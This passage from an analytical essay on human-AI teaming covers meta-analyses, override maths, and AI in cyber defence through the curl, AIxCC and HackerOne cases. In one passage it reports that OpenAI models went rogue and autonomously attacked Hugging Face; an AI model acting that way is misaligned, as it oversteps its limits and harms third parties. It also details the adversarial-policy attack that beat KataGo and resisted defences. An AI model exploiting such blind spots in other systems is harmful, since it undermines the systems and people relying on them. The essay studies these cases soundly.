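The paper suggests having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. All seven studies already did this, so it is not enough to produce a gain, and there is no study without it to compare against to tell whether it helps. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to notice than a real one's.

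### The 2024 meta-analysis and its replies

Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same split in their 2024 meta-analysis, which covers many more fields. It combines 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the team did worse than the baseline.

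| Team compared with | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

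In experiments where the AI was stronger than the person, the baseline was the AI alone, so −0.54 is the average effect of adding a person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so poor judgement about when to trust the machine directly affected the result.

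In a decision task, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. Choosing a chess move is therefore a decision, while writing a working attack is closer to creation, so the split looks slightly more hopeful for hacking than for chess. But the figure for creation comes from only 34 effects, and its interval includes zero. A later review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that people had somewhat more creative ideas with generative AI than without it (+0.27). That comparison does not show how the AI would have done alone.

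Results also varied widely around the averages. Sampling error can't explain about 98% of the variation in how teams performed compared with the better partner alone. Task type and the partners' relative strength explain some of that, but much remains unexplained, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have been the start of an improvement that made the older results out of date. But the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, again found that teams did worse than the better partner alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments of the 54 reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

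Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

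Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31, while teams given both did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. This account is plausible, but it rests on 24 effects, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others.

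Hacking contests give unusually good feedback because the scoring system accepts or rejects a flag at once. In correspondence chess, a player may wait months to learn whether overruling the engine was a mistake, and may never find out if the game is drawn.

### What keeps a person useful

The simplest way to improve the balance is to give the person more time for each choice, so that they can catch more errors and withdraw more mistaken objections. This fits the chess record, in which people lost their edge first in the fastest games, but it is an inference, not the result of an experiment that varied the time per decision. At an error rate of 1%, even a perfect supervisor fixes only one choice in 100, so the benefit of that correction has to outweigh the effort of reviewing all 100.

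#### Different mistakes

More time won't help a person who makes the same mistakes as the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong on 10 cases in 100 and the person on 20. If the person's 20 errors include all of the machine's 10, the person can't correct any of them. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the person will be right on about eight of the machine's 10 errors but wrong on about 18 of the 90 cases that the machine gets right. A person who overruled the machine at every disagreement would be right only 31% of the time. So the person needs to make different errors from the machine and have some sense of when to overrule it.

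Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the correlation between two partners' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers by confidence can beat the better partner. The principle is sound, but the threshold is doubtful for strong machines. The simple formula applies to partners who do little better than guessing, and its threshold rises with accuracy, although Guo, Wu and Yiu write that more accurate partners need less correlation. The result also leaves out discussion that leads to an answer neither partner had at the start, as happened when an expert helped a stuck hacking agent make progress again.

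*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines the same condition as AI improves. A team can beat both partners only if the AI becomes strong enough to help before it becomes strong enough to replace the person. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the later the AI starts to help and the sooner it can replace the person, so the period in between shrinks and may disappear. In this model, a person who knows something the machine doesn't stays useful for longer, but not indefinitely.

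Designers can also choose a machine whose strengths fit the person's. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines specialised AI components, some built to agree with people and some to cover their weaknesses. Teams using the combination were up to 9% more accurate than teams using a standard AI, even though each component alone was less accurate than the standard AI. This result compares two kinds of team, so it doesn't show whether either kind was more accurate than its AI alone.

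#### A quick check

A person who objects too often can still help a stronger machine if an independent test checks the objections. In the earlier example, the machine erred 1% of the time and only 9% of the person's objections were right. Suppose the person overrides the machine only when the test confirms an objection, and the test confirms 90% of the right objections and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 choices, it would confirm 4.5 of the 5 right objections and about 2.5 of the 49.5 wrong ones. About 65% of the overrides would then be right, so the person would help.

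Hacking has many checks of this kind. A player who doubts that an input triggers a flaw can run the program and see whether it crashes. But a machine can usually run the same test, and the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did so routinely. A person's check therefore helps only if the machine can't do it. When experts reviewed AI patches in the laboratory, they still had to judge for the machine whether a repair had quietly changed what a program is supposed to do, and this wasn't quick.

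#### Waiting until the machine is stuck

A person can also avoid most wrong overrides by leaving the machine alone until it stops making progress. The person then intervenes only in stuck cases, where the machine's error rate is much higher than it is overall. If the machine would fail in 80% of these cases, the person with s = 0.5 and f = 0.05 is right in 98% of interventions. A wrong intervention also does less harm, because there is usually little progress to lose.

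With a person's help, the guided hacking agent solved two of the five puzzles it had failed. The person could see that the agent was stuck. The method depends on this, so it doesn't help when a machine is confidently wrong and shows no sign of being stuck.

A related approach is to divide the work in advance, so that people spend their time on the parts where they are stronger instead of second-guessing the machine's answers. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better team results relative to the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this association as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other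 ways.

#### Unequal stakes

If all errors do equal damage, a person's objections must be right more than half the time to help the team. If a missed error does 20 times as much damage as a mistaken objection, only 1 in 21 objections, or just under 5%, must be right to break even. The person who was right only 9% of the time now helps. In 1,000 choices, they prevent five errors that would each do 20 units of damage and spoil 49.5 choices at one unit each. This reduces the total damage by about 50 units, even though the team's accuracy falls from 99% to 94.6%.

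Vaccaro and colleagues cite rare but very harmful errors as a reason to keep people involved in medical diagnosis and bail decisions, even where AI is more accurate on average. The higher value of G applies only if the person catches those errors in particular, so catching half of all errors is not enough if the very harmful ones are among those missed.

The stakes can also make it unwise for a person to override the machine. If a mistaken override loses five times as much as a correct one gains, the break-even share of correct overrides rises to 83%. Even the supervisor of the machine that errs 10% of the time, who was right in 53% of cases, should then not override it.

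### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

All these calculations treat the machine's error rate as fixed, but an opponent can change it by choosing which problems the machine faces. The clearest case comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

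Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary began with a randomly initialised network and played against a series of fixed versions of KataGo, each harder to beat than the last. To plan its moves, it could check what KataGo's neural network would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against a version that did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

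This adversary found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo didn't defend the group in time, and the adversary captured all of it. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the repaired KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimated made it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the unrepaired version when that version examined 10 million positions per move. Finding this weakness took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

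The adversary beat KataGo but was not good at Go. It lost to human amateurs, who would have had no chance against KataGo. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a single rating for playing strength cannot represent them.

Human experts then learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without computer help during the game. A machine had discovered the attack by playing many games with access to its opponent's network. So a person can beat a far stronger machine, at least after another machine has found a weakness.

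These games set a person against a machine, so they don't measure what a person would add to KataGo as a partner. The override model suggests the contribution could be large. A supervisor who knew the attack could ignore KataGo's ordinary moves and step in only when a ring began to form, and in those positions the supervisor would be right nearly every time. This is a prediction rather than a match result.

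A person can be useful to a machine that is stronger on average if the machine's errors are concentrated in positions the person can recognise. A machine that errs in 1% of positions might have a 1% chance of error in every position, or it might always fail in one recognisable kind of position and play perfectly in the rest. If the errors are spread evenly, a supervisor who objects now and then will do more harm than good. If they all occur in one kind of position, a supervisor who knows that kind can correct every error and leave the other moves alone. An opponent who also knows it will steer every game there, so the 1% error rate measured in ordinary games is a poor guide to how often the machine will fail against that opponent.

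A supervisor of this kind is unnecessary if the developers can remove the weakness. The rule against early passing stopped the first trick, but the ring attack has been harder to prevent. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary with further training could still exploit the weakness in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist their attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tried stronger defences, including a simulated arms race in which an adversary kept searching for new attacks and the defender kept training against them. The resulting program withstood the original attack, but the method had the same weakness as practising from positions the attack produces. A human supervisor can watch for rings only because researchers have published the attack, and cannot watch in the same way for a weakness nobody has found yet.

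## Do contest results carry over to real cyber defence?

Chess and the hacking contests suggest an argument for leaving the defence of real networks to machines:

1. Machines keep improving.
2. As they improve, a person's contribution falls to nothing or below.
3. The defender's rivals, the attackers, will therefore drop the person.
4. So a defender who keeps a person in the loop will lose.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The second is true of only some of a defender's work, and the third is probably right about the search for flaws. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It depends on the assumptions that attack and defence are the same job with the same time limits, as in chess, and that a defender who keeps a person on the team must give that person the tasks where seconds matter.

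### Better machines, uneven judgement

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it planned to let anyone download. On CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code and confirming that they are real, the company claimed a score of 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these results, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. If these results are right, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders, but not yet at exploiting them. Both tests set a model to work on code with no defender watching for an intruder, so they are weak evidence of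 how an attack on a guarded network would go.

Machines have also improved outside tests. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Language models labelled the reports, and people settled the disagreements. Among reports that involved AI and had a definite verdict, the share that maintainers accepted rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. The curl project closed its bug bounty in January 2026, when fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities. By April that share had recovered to about 16%.

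The best reply to the first premise is that machines are improving unevenly. A crash is easy to check, but deciding whether it matters takes knowledge of how people use the software. A case from curl shows the difference. In October 2026 curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

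| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but correctly identified a vulnerability in only five (11%). The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

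These verdicts are not neutral, because curl had recently raised its requirements for calling a bug a vulnerability, and an overloaded team has a reason to grade reports down. People who report bugs are also poor at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs, as curl's maintainer acknowledges. Still, a system that published a security advisory for each finding would have issued at least 36 that the project thought pointless, and curl's many users would have had to act on them.

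However, the same scanner found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. When a program uploaded data over HTTP/2, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, and then possibly run the attacker's code. The maintainers think a successful attack is unlikely but rated the flaw high severity. A project that ignored machine reports to reduce its maintainers' workload would have missed it.

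So whether the second premise holds depends on the task. A person now adds little to this scanner in judging whether code has a bug, but still adds a lot in judging whether the bug is a security problem for the project's users. A machine that had studied the project's past decisions might do better at the second task.

### Will attackers drop the person?

Attackers have better reasons than defenders to do so. They have no service to keep running, and they lose little when many attempts fail. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to be right only once. Being able to keep trying with little effort therefore suits attackers.

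In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) describes the attack as autonomous. A criminal group might still want people to choose its victims or negotiate a ransom, but it may not need them for the break-in.

A legal version of this competition also takes place on HackerOne, a platform where organisations receive reports of flaws from outsiders, often for a reward. HackerOne ranks these outsiders by reputation. The Israeli company Tenzai finished first for the third quarter of 2026, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. It used GLM 5.2, an earlier downloadable model from Z.ai. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes this as a three-month contest in which entrants look for holes in the networks of government agencies,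 banks, hotels and airlines.

These are live systems with flaws nobody planted, so the result is closer to real practice than a capture-the-flag score is. But it is a loose contest, because entrants do not all attempt the same tasks. FireCompass (2026), another company with an AI agent on the platform, says the leaderboards reset each quarter and change daily. It bases its own claims to top-three places on boards filtered by country, type of entrant and type of target. A third company, Shinobi, says it led the business board on 10 August, in the same quarter that Tenzai won. These claims can both be true, since the leaderboards change daily.

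On HackerOne, the organisation that receives a report normally makes the final decision on it. At curl, for example, the maintainers decide how severe a reported flaw is and close the report themselves. Tenzai's rank therefore probably depends on many judgements by people at other organisations, perhaps helped by software. It doesn't show how much Tenzai's own staff checked the reports before sending them.

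XBOW, an earlier leader, reported 285 vulnerabilities on its way to the top of HackerOne's US board. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to conventional programs that confirm each finding by fixed rules. He advises against trusting a language model's report that a vulnerability exists. This supports the third premise as it applies to finding flaws and proving they are real, though the owners of the affected systems still had to decide what to do about them.

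### How defence differs from a contest

If attackers removed people from their teams, a defender that kept one might respond more slowly. In chess, being slower is a direct disadvantage because both players face the same board and clock. Cyber defence differs from chess in several ways, and not all of them favour keeping a person.

A contest has fixed rules and a score that decides the result, but even a careful score leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues explain that in the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch that stopped the attack but failed the project's functional tests did not lower a system's accuracy. The organisers reasoned that a system might not have all the tests, and that a project's own testing would catch such a patch. On a hospital network, a patch like this might stop a scanner from working. Someone has to decide what the machine should protect and what it may sacrifice. This is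 a reason to keep a person involved, though that person might do much of the work beforehand by setting limits.

Attackers and defenders have unequal tasks, which favours automation, at least in the search for flaws. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, calls the accumulated weakness of old software a problem "beyond human scale", and no team of people could read all of that software. But a defender has advantages that a chess player lacks. The defender usually has the source code, can test a repair on a copy, and can remove a flaw before anyone attacks it, all without having to match the attacker move for move.

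The risk that a patch will break something is a stronger reason to keep a person involved when patches are harder to test. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators of critical infrastructure tend to run heavily customised equipment and often struggle to test patches on it. Automatic testing could also be most valuable to these operators. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, says his conversations with them often turn to the systems' ability to check their own patches. If a machine could test a patch on a faithful copy of the equipment, this reason for keeping a person would be weaker.

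Owners also have to accept the help. Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations when its researcher Tyler Nighswander spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. The need for their consent keeps people involved for now, although an owner who trusts a system can give it permission in advance. It is not evidence that people improve the result.

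Mistakes in real cyber defence often harm third parties. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency that joined DARPA in running the contest, links ransomware attacks to patients being sent to neighbouring hospitals and to an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases. If that figure comes from the hospitals that took the extra patients, part of the increase simply reflects their arrival. Either way, a failure in a hospital's security harms people who had no say in it. This favours having a person who can answer for a risky repair, but it also counts against a person who works slowly, because delay harms patients too.

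### What became of the contest's real flaws

The real flaws found in the AI Cyber Challenge provided a small test of whether software owners would accept contest results. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27. The number probably grew as people worked through the records, and it also depends on when two crashes count as one flaw.

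The organisers did not let the systems report to the projects directly. Engineers at a security company, Ada Logics, first reproduced every flaw, in repeated rounds of testing and discussion with the teams, so that maintainers would receive only proven bugs. All 27 turned out to be reproducible, but some were still of little use to the projects:

- Some projects had changed the code in the meantime, and the flaw was gone.
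- Some flaws fell outside what a project treats as a security problem. Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tells its users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a file, so a finding that consists of an exception isn't a vulnerability.
- OSS-Fuzz had already found one flaw, but the project hadn't fixed it.

The delay may have made part of this work redundant. Woeste thinks some projects found the flaws first because the contest teams had already shared their fuzzing harnesses with them. She suggests that a system could check a finding against the project's documentation before reporting it. This check would have caught the POI cases, and it would automate another part of the person's job.

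Ada Logics sent patches from the contest systems along with the reports "in several cases". There seems to be no public count of how many the maintainers accepted, rejected or rewrote. Zhang and colleagues credit the systems with producing 12 patches, but it is unclear how many are in use.

The later record is clearer. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the contest, has reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36 (58% of those reported). Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects. Nine have fixes, and maintainers are working on eight more that they have confirmed. The two teams' totals probably overlap with DARPA's 83.

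The systems also needed human work before others could use them. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven were still largely unusable outside their own teams more than half a year after the contest. Atlantis, the winning system, required more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, in a cloud environment that no longer existed. The researchers moved it to a new framework, ran it on eight projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity.

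Brown gave a more hopeful picture on DARPA's podcast in September 2025, saying that anyone could run a version of Trail of Bits' Buttercup on a laptop. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that some teams released such versions. They are also promoting their own framework, and several of them belong to Team Atlanta. But other finalists also had to rebuild parts of their systems for use outside the contest, even though the systems had run there for six days without people. They had to produce reports that people could read, whereas the contest had required only data for a scoring program.

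### The queue for human attention

The strongest case for autonomy is that people are too slow, however good their decisions are. Liu and colleagues identified 23 reports of bugs that AI had discovered in 2025, and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. Over the whole study, maintainers confirmed about 26% of such reports, rejected about 12%, and left 62% without a clear verdict. Some of these were undecided only because they were recent, but the undecided share of all AI-involved reports grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026.

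Much of the work is checking bug reports. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers (steps or code that should trigger the bug), compared with 5% of other reproducers. Yet they took about one fewer action per report on AI-discovered bugs than on comparable ones. Maintainers therefore seem to be giving less care to the reports that may need it most.

The maintainer of curl writes on daniel.haxx.se that invented vulnerability reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. He calls the new problem "high volume, high quality". In recent months curl has received hundreds of reports, all with some AI involvement, and its main developers feel overloaded. Of the 41 real problems in the November batch, 11 were still waiting when he wrote about them.

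Reports pile up quickly when they arrive faster than maintainers can assess them. Suppose a project receives ten reports a day and its maintainers can assess eight. After 50 days, 100 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 12 days. If the maintainers took more care over each report, the queue would be longer. But if the reporters' own tools filtered out three reports in every ten, only seven would arrive each day and the queue would start to shrink, with the maintainers still making every final decision.

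Better preparation does seem to help. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs under their own rules, which require submitters to make the bug reproducible, verify the AI's claims and have a person answer for the report. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. The trial was small and run by the people who wrote the rules, but its 70% acceptance rate is far above the 26% in their main data.

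Another approach is to add more people. In June 2026 Trail of Bits assigned dozens of engineers to work with open-source maintainers, using OpenAI's models to look for bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues in 19 projects. The models produced far more findings than maintainers could sift alone, and the engineers did some of the sifting, which few projects could afford on their own.

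curl has chosen to spread the work in public. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity openly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Its maintainer accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users receive the repair. Here, a shortage of human attention has a direct security cost.

Automatic repair would shorten the queue, but it is risky. Some of the proposed patches in the November batch were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often people had to work out the fix. A system that acted on every report without review would have added at least one flaw, unless curl's tests had caught it.

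### Before an attack and during one

How long a defender should spend reviewing a patch before installing it depends on how soon an attacker is likely to find the same flaw. Suppose a bad patch and a successful attack would do equal damage, and a five-day review removes a 2% risk of a bad patch. If the chance that someone exploits the flaw is 0.1% a day, the delay adds a risk of about 0.5%, so the defender should review first. At 1% a day the delay adds about 4.9%, and the defender should install the patch immediately and review it afterwards.

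For most flaws that a defender finds in advance, the daily risk is probably nearer the lower figure. Many of the flaws that AI finds in curl require strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The risk rises once a flaw is public. When curl announces a fix, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fix, and attackers can do the same. Better attacking machines therefore leave less time for review, especially for the flaws that matter.

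The argument for autonomy is strongest during an attack, when there may be only minutes to respond and a person who has to approve every step could lose the network even while making good decisions. But the first response need not be a permanent repair. In a press release about its own product, Tenzai (2026) claims that its system can immediately add rules to a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a website, and guide developers towards a lasting fix. This division of work makes sense because a bad firewall rule may block legitimate customers for a while but can be removed quickly, whereas a bad change to the program may go unnoticed for months.

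Shen reports that Hugging Face also used a machine to respond in July, when it deployed GLM 5.2 to contain the attack by OpenAI's models. So people at the company chose to bring in a model, but we can't tell from that alone which decisions they then left to it. The case is good evidence that defenders find such models useful under attack, but only weakly supports the idea that the response could have worked without people.

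A defender can therefore let the machine respond without a person for the first few minutes of an attack and keep a person involved in the days before and after. The person would decide in advance which actions the machine may take alone, such as blocking an address or disconnecting one computer, and for how long.

### Would narrow systems be enough?

Finding and repairing flaws in advance doesn't obviously require an agent that can set its own goals. The contest systems carried out a fixed sequence of tasks, and FuzzingBrain's later results show that such a system can find real flaws in ordinary software. It could run overnight and leave its proofs and patches for the maintainers. If it failed, the project would lose some computing time.

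Narrow systems work poorly in new surroundings. The contest's organisers supplied the harnesses and a standard way to build each program. Medical devices usually come with only compiled code, so Trail of Bits had to develop an entirely new system to examine them. An organisation with many kinds of equipment might need several such tools and people to maintain each one.

Responding to an intruder is harder to reduce to a fixed sequence of steps. The machine may have to read unfamiliar records, work out how the attacker got in, and guess where they will go next. That favours a more open-ended agent. Hugging Face turned to a general-purpose model in an emergency, though one incident can't show that a narrower tool would have failed. However, an agent that can change anything on the network could do as much damage as the intruder. A compromise would be to let the agent investigate widely but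 limit it to a few actions that people can easily undo, though so few actions might not stop a capable attacker.
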